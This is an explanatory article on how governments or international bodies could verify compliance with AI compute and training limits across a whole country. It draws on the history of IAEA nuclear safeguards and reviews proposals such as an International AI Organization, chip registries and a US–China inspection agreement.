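# Verifying AI compute and training across a whole country

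## What it means to verify a whole country

Jurisdiction-wide verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether everyone under one government's authority follows a rule about AI, including at places the government has not declared. Site-level verification is narrower and checks what happened at one known data centre. Most proposals for enforcing limits on AI begin at the site level, with inspectors who visit, count the machines, read the logs and confirm what the machines did. The most developed model for the wider task comes from nuclear arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, plans and evaluates its inspections for each state as a whole, which it calls the state-level concept.

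### Compute, chips and thresholds

Compute is the calculating capacity used to train or run AI systems. Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An AI chip is a processor built or mainly used for training or running AI models. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, often many thousands of them, with the power, cooling and network links that let them work together. Training produces a model. Over weeks or months, the chips process a vast amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer, though the total grows with the number of users. Most AI chips can do both jobs, so the presence of many chips does not by itself show that a data centre is training models.

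Rules focus on compute because chips are physical objects, unlike data and code, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives further reasons: the compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and inspectors can measure what the hardware does. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

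A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reducing the risks. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and sustains 40% of that in practice, would complete about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^25 operations would then take some 290,000 chip-days, or roughly 3,200 chips working for three months.

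The threshold is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose it as an example partly because it breaks down clearly into things a verifier can check. They expect that agreements may later have to cover inference or further training after the main run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that even if a verifier proved beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train, somebody would still have to show that this limit protects people.

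### Correctness and completeness

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. This confidence need not amount to certainty. The verifier must be separate from the party being verified, and may be an international body, another state, a regulator or an outside auditor. A developer's report on itself is therefore not verification, although verification usually starts with one.

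A state's declaration is its report of what it has and does. For AI, it might list the country's data centres, the chips in each and the large training runs they carried out. A verifier can check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what it says is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it includes everything the state should have declared. The terms come from nuclear inspection. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) said it has the right and the obligation to verify correctness and completeness in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Correctness there means that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness means that no undeclared material or activity exists.

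Completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. An inspector can test correctness by checking each item a state has declared, but has no list of the items the state left out. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, nuclear inspectors historically started with the correctness of a state's first report, and they cannot deal effectively with completeness without a high degree of cooperation from the state. This is a problem because a state with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate.

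Baker and colleagues divide the AI problem along similar lines. A verifier has to establish that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for the use of every known data centre and confirming that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists comparable aims for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements: to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

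As an illustration, the nuclear aims correspond to three kinds of cheating in AI: a company might describe a declared training run falsely, it might carry out a secret run in a declared data centre, or somebody might build a secret data centre. A thorough inspection of known sites has a fair chance of catching the first two, but it would not find a secret data centre.

### Why clean sites do not add up to a clean country

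In another hypothetical case, a country declares ten data centres holding 200,000 AI chips, and inspectors find every chip and confirm every log. Another 3,200 chips are in an undeclared warehouse, and by the arithmetic above they could exceed 10^25 FLOP in three months. Inspections of the ten declared sites would not reveal them.

Inspectors could raise their confidence in each of the ten declared sites from 95% to 99.9% and still know nothing more about an undeclared eleventh, because the government under suspicion drew up the list. A government that means to cheat has every reason to keep its declared sites compliant, so inspectors should expect to find compliant sites whether or not the government is honest.

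Site results can also mislead even when the list of sites is complete. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many locations, could let several modest pools of chips (5,000 is their example) together carry out a large run. If four sites each contribute 3 × 10^24 operations to the same model, each site stays below a limit of 10^25 but the model exceeds it by a fifth, so someone has to add up the operations across sites.

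A country could also move chips between sites to mislead inspectors. The IAEA lists borrowing nuclear material from another facility during an inspection as a known way to conceal a diversion. Similarly, inspectors could count a truckload of AI chips at one site on Monday and count the same chips at another on Thursday. Each count would be accurate, but the national total would include those chips twice. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare serial numbers across sites or visit several at once. Either approach would still leave gaps between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as the most straightforward method and one that verifiers could use today, but also as labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

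Verifying a whole country can also mean checking activity outside its borders. Comprehensive nuclear agreements cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". The last phrase matters even more for AI, because a developer can rent chips abroad and use them over a network. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists such renting as a way to evade checks that depend on where hardware is. Governments already treat this as a problem. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A verifier that checked only within a country's borders would miss runs on chips rented abroad, and would need the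 host country's help to check them.

For all these reasons, Scher and Thiergart propose that a verifier first locate the country's AI compute, then rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and then check what the remaining sites are doing. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, which they think may be difficult to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise treats detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts frontier AI.

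### Who checks whom

Writers use "verification" for at least three arrangements, and a good result under one of them is no substitute for a result under another.

In the first case, an international body or a rival state checks a state's compliance, as in nuclear safeguards. The government itself might cheat, and it could use its intelligence services, secrecy laws and power to silence witnesses to hide this. Baker and colleagues therefore ask whether a method would still work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

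In the second case, a public authority checks companies on its own territory. For example, the EU's AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models, and Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes fines set as a percentage of a firm's worldwide turnover. This is easier in one respect, because a government can demand documents, search premises and consult its own customs records. Not every government is set up to do this. Lee and Hedlin write in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the main federal testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They say the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies but splits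 oversight among several agencies.

In the third arrangement, an international body examines the national regulator. It checks whether the government has an authority with adequate powers and staff, whether that authority inspects companies, and whether it acts on what it finds. The international body does not need to inspect data centres itself. The IAEA makes a similar assessment as part of its own nuclear inspection work. One of the six factors it weighs when designing its approach to a state is the technical capability of the national or regional accounting system, including whether the responsible authority carries out its own inspections or audits.

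A country can violate limits on AI training even if its regulator passes an audit. For example, an excellent regulator with no authority over the defence ministry could pass while the ministry trains a forbidden model. Only verification that covers the whole country would have a chance of detecting this. Conversely, a country with a weak regulator may contain no violations.

Still, the international arrangements depend on the domestic one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, discussed a much more modest scheme, a channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of AI accidents. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major companies to report serious incidents.

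### What a country-wide finding would claim

A certificate for one site might read, "From 1 March to 31 May the 20,000 chips at this address ran the declared workloads, and none of those was a training run above 10^25 FLOP." Inspectors with enough access could check all of it, because it covers a fixed set of machines over fixed dates. A finding for a country would have to read more like "We found no sign of an undeclared training run above the threshold anywhere under this government's authority." This finding reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how likely the search was to detect such a run.

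Suppose a verifier starts out believing there is a 10% chance of a hidden training run, and its methods never raise a false alarm. If its search had a 20% chance of catching a hidden run, finding nothing lowers the 10% to about 8%. If the search had a 90% chance, finding nothing lowers it to about 1%. The verifier could publish the same statement in both cases. Readers of a country-wide finding therefore need to know how likely the verifier was to notice a violation, which is hardly a concern for a site where inspectors saw everything.

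Nuclear inspectors have long made findings of this kind. The IAEA's strongest finding, the "broader conclusion," is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. The agency bases it on finding no indication of diversion, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It acknowledges that it cannot offer absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance.

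The IAEA's results for 2024 show the gap between the broad finding and a narrow one. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states, 137 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors further information and access to more locations. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 137. For 61 others it could conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material and activities, even with decades of practice and a legal right to ask about them. The narrower finding is not an accusation against those states.

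### Whether any such regime exists for AI

As far as the public record shows, no international inspection regime for AI is in force as of late November 2026. The closest instruments either have not taken effect or do not involve inspection.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature a framework convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states, and by September 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). If the treaty took effect, a conference of the parties would interpret it and follow its implementation, but would not have the powers of a court or the right to impose sanctions.

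In September 2026, the United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). The accord commits ten countries to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. That cooperation could one day help with counting chips, but the accord is a declaration about supply chains. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the terms The Straits Times reported include no way to check compliance.

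Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. In the meantime, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes working on a smaller problem by developing checks on where exported chips are and who uses them. These checks are meant to strengthen US export controls now and to test tools that a future agreement would need.

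## How nuclear inspectors moved from single sites to whole states

From its founding in 1957, the IAEA concentrated on known nuclear facilities, one at a time. It began to judge states as a whole only after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had concealed a weapons programme.

### Counting material, one facility at a time

At first, a safeguards agreement covered only particular reactors, equipment and fuel. A state usually accepted one because its supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale, as Mayhew recounts in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020). The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In 1972 the IAEA's board approved the model text for these comprehensive safeguards agreements.

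The agreements covered whole countries, but in practice inspectors still worked from each state's list of declared facilities. The state reported what material it had and where, then gave inspectors access to those places and to the points where they could measure the material. Inspectors followed standard criteria at each facility, and staff at headquarters compared their results with the state's reports.

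The IAEA's objective was the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, which allows for losses in processing. A timeliness goal set how soon after a diversion inspectors should be able to detect it, and therefore how often they visited. They had to check material that a state could put straight into a weapon more often than material that still needed enrichment.

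The agency's findings were limited to what it inspected. In its first implementation report, for 1976, it said it had found no diversion of a significant quantity of "safeguarded nuclear material" in any of the 40 states it had inspected. As Mayhew points out, that phrase meant material that the states had declared. The agency reported much the same finding every year until the 1990s.

### What Iraq had hidden

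In a typical finding, the agency reported for 1990 that it had detected no diversion and thought it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. It gave no assurance about any other material. In 1991, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges, and had separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had discovered the work.

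In its next annual statement, the agency conceded that states could break their agreements without being detected, "particularly at non-declared facilities". It attributed this to limits on its information and its inspection practices.

The cases of South Africa and North Korea pushed the agency in the same direction. In 1991 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of IAEA member states, asked the agency to verify that South Africa's nuclear inventory was complete. In 1992, inspectors checking North Korea's first declaration found signs that it had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted, and American satellite images suggested there was a waste store linked to that work.

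Specialists still disagree about why inspectors had looked so little beyond declared sites. Some regard it as a practical habit, since comprehensive agreements had always covered all nuclear material. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist, told Mayhew that the agreements' general principles allowed a wider search but their detailed procedures dealt only with facilities. In February 1992 the board affirmed that the agreements also covered undeclared material. That settled the scope of the agency's duty, but inspectors still had few tools for carrying it out. They could request a special inspection, but before 1992 the agency had formally invoked this power only three times, always at declared locations. An AI agreement would leave inspectors in a similar position if it promised completeness without specifying how they could check for it.

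### From Programme 93+2 to the state-level concept

In December 1993 the agency named its reform effort Programme 93+2. Staff sorted the possible measures by the legal authority they required. The agency could adopt some under existing agreements, and the board accepted these in June 1995. The rest needed new consent from each state, and they became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. A protocol gives the agency's inspectors an extra right of entry, which the agency calls complementary access.

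States have been slow to accept these powers. In June 2025, 28 years after the board approved the model text, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements still had no additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

In states that did accept the protocol, the agency had two overlapping sets of procedures, which it began combining into "integrated safeguards", starting with Australia in 2001. *IAEA Safeguards System*, by Bytchkov and Cooley, describes the early version as a "formal superposition" of state-level checks on facility-level ones. Jill Cooley had directed concepts and planning in the agency's safeguards department. The agency first defined integrated safeguards as "the optimum combination" of its measures, but changed this to "an optimized combination" after realising that no single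 combination would suit every state.

The term "state-level concept" first appeared in the IAEA's implementation report for 2004. As the IAEA (2014) defines it, the agency considers all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities when applying safeguards there, within the limits of that state's agreement. The concept applies to all states, but the agency began with those that had both agreements and a clean finding, and in 2005 reported that it intended to write individual approaches for all other states with comprehensive agreements, according to Renis and Aparo in *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*. From 2010 it worked to replace standard criteria with objectives chosen for each state.

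In 2012 some member states objected to both the concept and the agency's explanation of it. Some of the suspicion came from the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which the agency had used since 2001. The phrase gave the impression that irrelevant or unverified information might sway the agency's conclusions, and the agency stopped using it. At the General Conference's request, the agency explained its thinking in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) and published a supplement a year later. The arguments over equal treatment have continued.

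### The yearly cycle

The 2018 edition of the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* lists three kinds of information that the agency uses about a state: the state's own declarations and reports, data from the agency's verification work, and other relevant information. The third kind includes satellite images, trade data, technical publications and whatever other governments choose to supply. Some governments, for example, report enquiries for nuclear-related goods that suppliers have refused. Bytchkov and Cooley say that the overwhelming majority of the information still comes from the states themselves and from the agency's own work.

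A state evaluation group, a team of IAEA staff assigned to the country, then checks whether the state's reports are internally consistent and whether they agree with inspectors' findings and everything else the agency knows. The group records the results, along with any anomalies, in a state evaluation report. Suppose a state declares a single research reactor and no enrichment, but a foreign supplier has turned down its order for centrifuge parts. The order doesn't prove that the state is enriching uranium, because the parts may have another use, but it gives the group a reason to question the government and perhaps visit a workshop.

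The same group writes the state-level approach, which is the agency's internal plan for that country. The group starts from the three detection aims common to all comprehensive agreements. It turns these into specific technical objectives using pathway analysis, which maps the routes by which the state could obtain weapons material. For each objective, the group identifies measures inspectors can use, listing more than one where possible so that inspectors have some flexibility and the agency can compare costs. Several levels of senior management and a committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The state never sees the finished plan, although the agency consults the state's nuclear authority about practical matters such as remote monitoring.

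An annual implementation plan schedules the inspections and other work that the approach requires. One visit can serve several objectives. In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and took nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two per location. With so few visits per location, it matters a great deal where the agency sends its inspectors. Complementary access visits help it look for undeclared activities, but staff do much of that search in offices by collecting and comparing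 information about the state.

At the end of the cycle, the agency draws a conclusion for each state. Before it can conclude that a state is complying, the agency must do enough inspection and evaluation, address every anomaly and find nothing that it judges to be a proliferation concern. It can also decline to draw a conclusion. In a statement to the agency's board, the EU (2026) noted that the IAEA could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

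Sometimes the IAEA's legal powers are too weak for it to reach a conclusion about a state. In June 2025, 13 states still had an old form of protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material. This protocol suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report and the agency's right to carry out verification there. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a conclusion for these states. This reflects the weakness of the old protocol and does not imply that they are cheating.

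### What the broader conclusion permits

The agency can draw the broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. Mayhew reports that the agency can take four to ten years to first reach this conclusion for a state, and in rare cases longer.

The agency must reaffirm the broader conclusion every year. Mayhew knew of only one state that had lost it, Libya, for 2019. More recently, the agency was again unable to draw the conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The EU noted that the agency had found no indication of a proliferation concern there.

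Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can apply integrated safeguards, which often means less routine inspection at declared sites. As a simplified example, spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a state needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. If the agency is confident that there is no hidden reprocessing plant anywhere in the country, the theft of some spent fuel is a less urgent danger, and inspectors can check the fuel less often. An AI verifier might similarly check a country's declared chips less often if they were too few or too poorly connected for a large training run and it was confident that the country had no others.

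### How far the practice has spread

By the end of 2019, the agency had written state-level approaches for 132 of the 183 states where it applied safeguards. Bytchkov and Cooley give the breakdown by type of agreement:

| Agreements and findings | States | States with their own approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, with the broader conclusion | 69 | 67 |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, without the broader conclusion | 62 | 37 |
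| Comprehensive agreement only | 44 | 27 |
| Voluntary agreement with a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | 1 |
| Agreement covering specified items only | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 183 | 132 |

Nearly all states with the broader conclusion had an approach, but a much smaller share of other states did. All 27 approaches for states with only a comprehensive agreement were for countries with little or no nuclear material. The ten countries in that group with larger holdings or nuclear facilities had none, although they had not given the agency the extra access that an additional protocol provides.

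Coverage looked better when measured by nuclear material. The IAEA (2020) reported that the 131 states with both a comprehensive agreement and their own safeguards approach held 97% of the safeguarded material in all states with comprehensive agreements. That figure counts only declared material, so it is a poor guide to how well the agency covers a state that might be hiding some.

The total had barely grown since June 2018, when it stood at 131. In 2019 the agency began making its methods more consistent. The results of pathway analysis depended on each group's judgement of what a state could do and how quickly, a weakness that Bytchkov and Cooley also identified. The agency finalised a revised procedure in 2024, with performance targets for detection and standard ways of estimating how quickly a state could act. By June 2025 it had applied the new methods to 45 states with the broader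 conclusion and was still adapting them for states without that conclusion.

In 2018 the IAEA's director general prepared a report for the board on experience with state-level approaches under integrated safeguards. The best later evidence on cost comes from the revised procedure, under which the agency expected the same number of field activities a year or fewer in almost all the states concerned, while a few needed slightly more. That does not necessarily mean the new procedure is cheaper, because the agency had to keep the work within its existing resources. The count of field activities also excludes the time staff spend analysing information at headquarters.

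The evidence on effectiveness is weaker. The IAEA says that its revised procedure gives consistent and reproducible results, but several groups could follow it and all miss the same hidden plant. Bytchkov and Cooley wrote that nobody had independently assessed the state-level approaches, which outsiders cannot read. They also found that the annual implementation reports gave member states too little detail to tell whether safeguards had been effective in each country. Designers of an AI regime can therefore adopt the IAEA's procedure, but they have no measured success rate to show how well it finds hidden programmes.

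### Chips are not uranium

The IAEA built this cycle around nuclear material, so any application to AI is illustrative. There are obvious reasons to doubt that it would work, since computation leaves no physical residue, chips have many legitimate uses, and private companies lead AI development. The usual reply is that assessing a state as a whole does not depend on radioactivity, which is true of some parts of the cycle but much less true of others.

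The lack of residue matters most for inspection. In a nuclear plant, inspectors can take samples, and laboratory analysis may contradict what the operator told them. A chip used for three months to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather. Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea by checking the country's nuclear material, but AI inspectors would have no equivalent check once somebody had erased the logs.

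The Iraqi case gives more support to the reply. According to Mayhew, satellite images were a major source of the information that helped uncover the programme. Cameras, seals and trade records do not rely on radioactivity either. An evaluation group for AI could similarly look for contradictions between a government's declaration and data on chip sales, electricity use and building work. It would probably find them harder to resolve than nuclear inspectors do, because a sample can sometimes settle conflicting nuclear evidence, whereas an AI verifier might be left with suspicious electricity use and a plausible explanation for it.

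Chips are general-purpose, which makes them a poor counterpart to uranium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they know that a loss of 8 kilograms is serious. But a data centre could use 3,200 chips for lawful work and then for a forbidden training run, and inspectors who counted the chips afterwards would find none missing.

A research reactor is a closer comparison, since its operator can use it for science or to make plutonium in secret. Even when the IAEA worked facility by facility, its inspectors checked research reactors for undeclared irradiation, which would produce that plutonium. The aim of detecting undeclared production at declared facilities can therefore apply to AI. The significant quantity does not apply, because it reflects a rough physical lower limit on the material needed for a bomb. A compute threshold is a policy choice, and governments would have to revise it as developers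 learned to train capable models with less compute.

The first stream of information, the state's own declaration, is weaker for AI because companies play the leading role. The IAEA deals with governments and relies on national authorities that keep accounts of nuclear material. In AI, the companies that own the chips and train the models may know far more than the officials who would have to sign the declaration. The gap in US federal reporting law that Lee and Hedlin describe shows how serious this can be, since a government could send an honest declaration that was still badly incomplete. Either states would have to pass domestic reporting laws first, or the verifier would have to rely more on other sources. Companies also operate across borders, so the groups evaluating different countries would need to compare their findings.

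State evaluation holds up best against these objections, because it needs only several sources that a cheat would struggle to falsify together. The tailored approach also applies to AI, since a country with its own chip factories has different ways to cheat from one that rents all its compute abroad. Inspectors could likewise withhold a conclusion when the evidence is inadequate. They would need new ways to establish what chips had been used for, and for now those methods are less mature than weighing and sampling nuclear material.

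The yearly timetable would also need to change. The IAEA classes a route to weapons material as near-term if it would take two years or less, so a yearly review has a reasonable chance of catching some of those attempts before they succeed. But about 3,200 chips could complete a training run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold in three months, and a verifier that reviewed the evidence once a year might discover the run long after the model was finished. The verifier could gain time by watching for slower preparations, such as buying the chips and finding a building with enough power. A country that already had thousands of declared chips would not need those preparations, so the verifier would have to check how it was using the chips several times a year, or continuously.

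## Proposals and laws for auditing AI across a country

Researchers have drafted several schemes for auditing AI across whole countries, but no AI inspectorate runs a yearly cycle like the IAEA's. The schemes differ mainly over whom an international body should audit. One would have it audit national regulators, who would in turn oversee the companies, while others would send international inspectors into data centres or put every advanced AI chip on a register. Existing laws are narrower and deal with companies the authorities already know about.

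### How aviation, shipping and finance audit a regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) models its scheme on industries in which an international body audits governments. In aviation, that body is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state oversees its own airlines, airports and air navigation services. The audits cover five areas of regulation, including aviation law, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and the resolution of safety issues. ICAO can require a state to supply information, and its auditors can record a "significant safety concern" if the state may be unable to oversee its operators properly. ICAO then publishes how far each state complies.

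ICAO leaves enforcement to other governments, which can close their markets to foreign airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' oversight against ICAO's standards and can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its oversight falls short. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet ICAO's standards. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to keep its regulator up to ICAO's standards.

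Shipping works in much the same way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states but has no enforcement powers. If a state doesn't comply, foreign ports can turn away or detain its ships. Ships from other states may also face costly inspections and delays after dealing with its ports.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, checks both whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities carry them out effectively, judging effectiveness against 11 "immediate outcomes". It puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. An equivalent assessment for AI would check whether a regulator that can license training runs has ever refused a licence or found an unlicensed run.

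These audits are supplemented by outside evidence that an AI audit would lack. Unsafe aircraft land at foreign airports, where other authorities can inspect them, and crashes are very hard to hide. But a government could train a forbidden model and use it only inside its intelligence service, where foreign officials might never encounter it.

### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions for their oversight of civilian AI. Its auditors would check whether a state had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them, and would probably also assess outcomes, as the FATF does. National regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues see this as an advantage over an agency modelled on the IAEA, because countries with leading AI companies worry that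 foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. A state without enough expert staff could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

They sketch one possible set of standards, in which each state would have to license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP
- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of compute
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 data-centre-quality chips

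A developer would tell its regulator in advance about the training procedure, data and hardware it planned to use. Data centres could not sell computing time to unlicensed companies. They would also have to account for all the chips they bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

Under the example figures, a data centre just under the size limit could train a model that needs a licence without needing one itself, although the developer would still be breaking the law. At the speed assumed earlier for a modern chip, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A developer might also split a run among several small sites, so the proposal suggests that regulators consider how close together the sites are and how fast their connections are.

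Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export AI chips to it. International agreements often go unenforced because each government would rather let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that each member's own law imposed them by default. They admit that this would take more political will at the start and might fall apart if a key market left. They also expect software to be harder to control at a border than physical goods.

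An IAIO audit could reveal that a regulator had no list of large data centres or had never inspected one. It would not directly show whether anyone had carried out an unlicensed training run, and it would leave out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. It would help more if the IAIO also took the option of tracking who owns AI hardware and where it is, and compared this with what each regulator reported.

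Nobody has set up the IAIO. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and draw others in through trade. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines what he considers workable ways to verify international agreements on AI. He argues that investing now in research and state policy would make later agreements cheaper to verify and ease security concerns.

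### An agency backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also relies on certification but would put more pressure on the supply of chips. It starts with national rules for training runs above about 10^26 FLOP. A company would notify its government before such a run, and later might have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval. The largest data centres would continually send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips.

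To support those reports, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Regulators might eventually also inspect the data centres to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips and whether the hardware matched the usage reports.

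An International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes and monitor compliance with its safeguards. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, starting with shared tests of models and later trying out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified that state's regulation. It would begin by giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity in a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits.

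The threat to cut off chips is credible because so few companies can supply them. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. The threat would be weaker against a state that could make its own advanced chips, and a state with a large stock of chips could keep using them for some time after losing certification.

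Belfield's usage reports and chip challenges could reveal an undeclared run in a declared data centre, which a certificate for the regulator could easily miss. Random audits might also show that registered chips had disappeared. But nobody can challenge an unregistered chip, so smuggled or home-made chips in a secret building would escape these checks. The scheme also depends on frontier AI continuing to need large, visible concentrations of compute, and Belfield says that better algorithms or distributed training would greatly weaken the case for it.

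### Inspectors from Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a much stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate verification.

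The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. Trager and colleagues would start licensing models only at 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. The limits are set low to leave a margin of safety, because developers keep finding ways to get better models out of the same compute.

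Before a training run that needed approval, the state would have to report all the code and data and estimate the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would be at the data centre, and either country's could withhold approval. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but could not take data or storage devices away. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its capabilities looked worrying.

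The draft would also require any linked or co-located group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to find these groups, move them into declared facilities where necessary and submit a register. Private owners could keep their chips. The figure of 16 is based on the training limits, since that many H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, even at optimistic efficiency.

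This design does the most to uncover an undeclared run of those discussed here. Inspectors could compare the register with supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblower reports, and could make challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Even so, Scher and colleagues regard a secret project on undeclared chips as a significant challenge, especially if a government undermined the search on its own territory. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days, by the arithmetic used earlier, so much smaller sites matter too. Finding those would require help from the domestic authorities.

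Challenge inspections could become a source of dispute. Under Article III, the Executive Council must approve them, and its proactive decisions require consensus. Read alone, the article would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, so whether either could do so in practice depends on the detailed procedure. Both countries would continue to gather their own intelligence, which would give them some protection if the joint system stalled.

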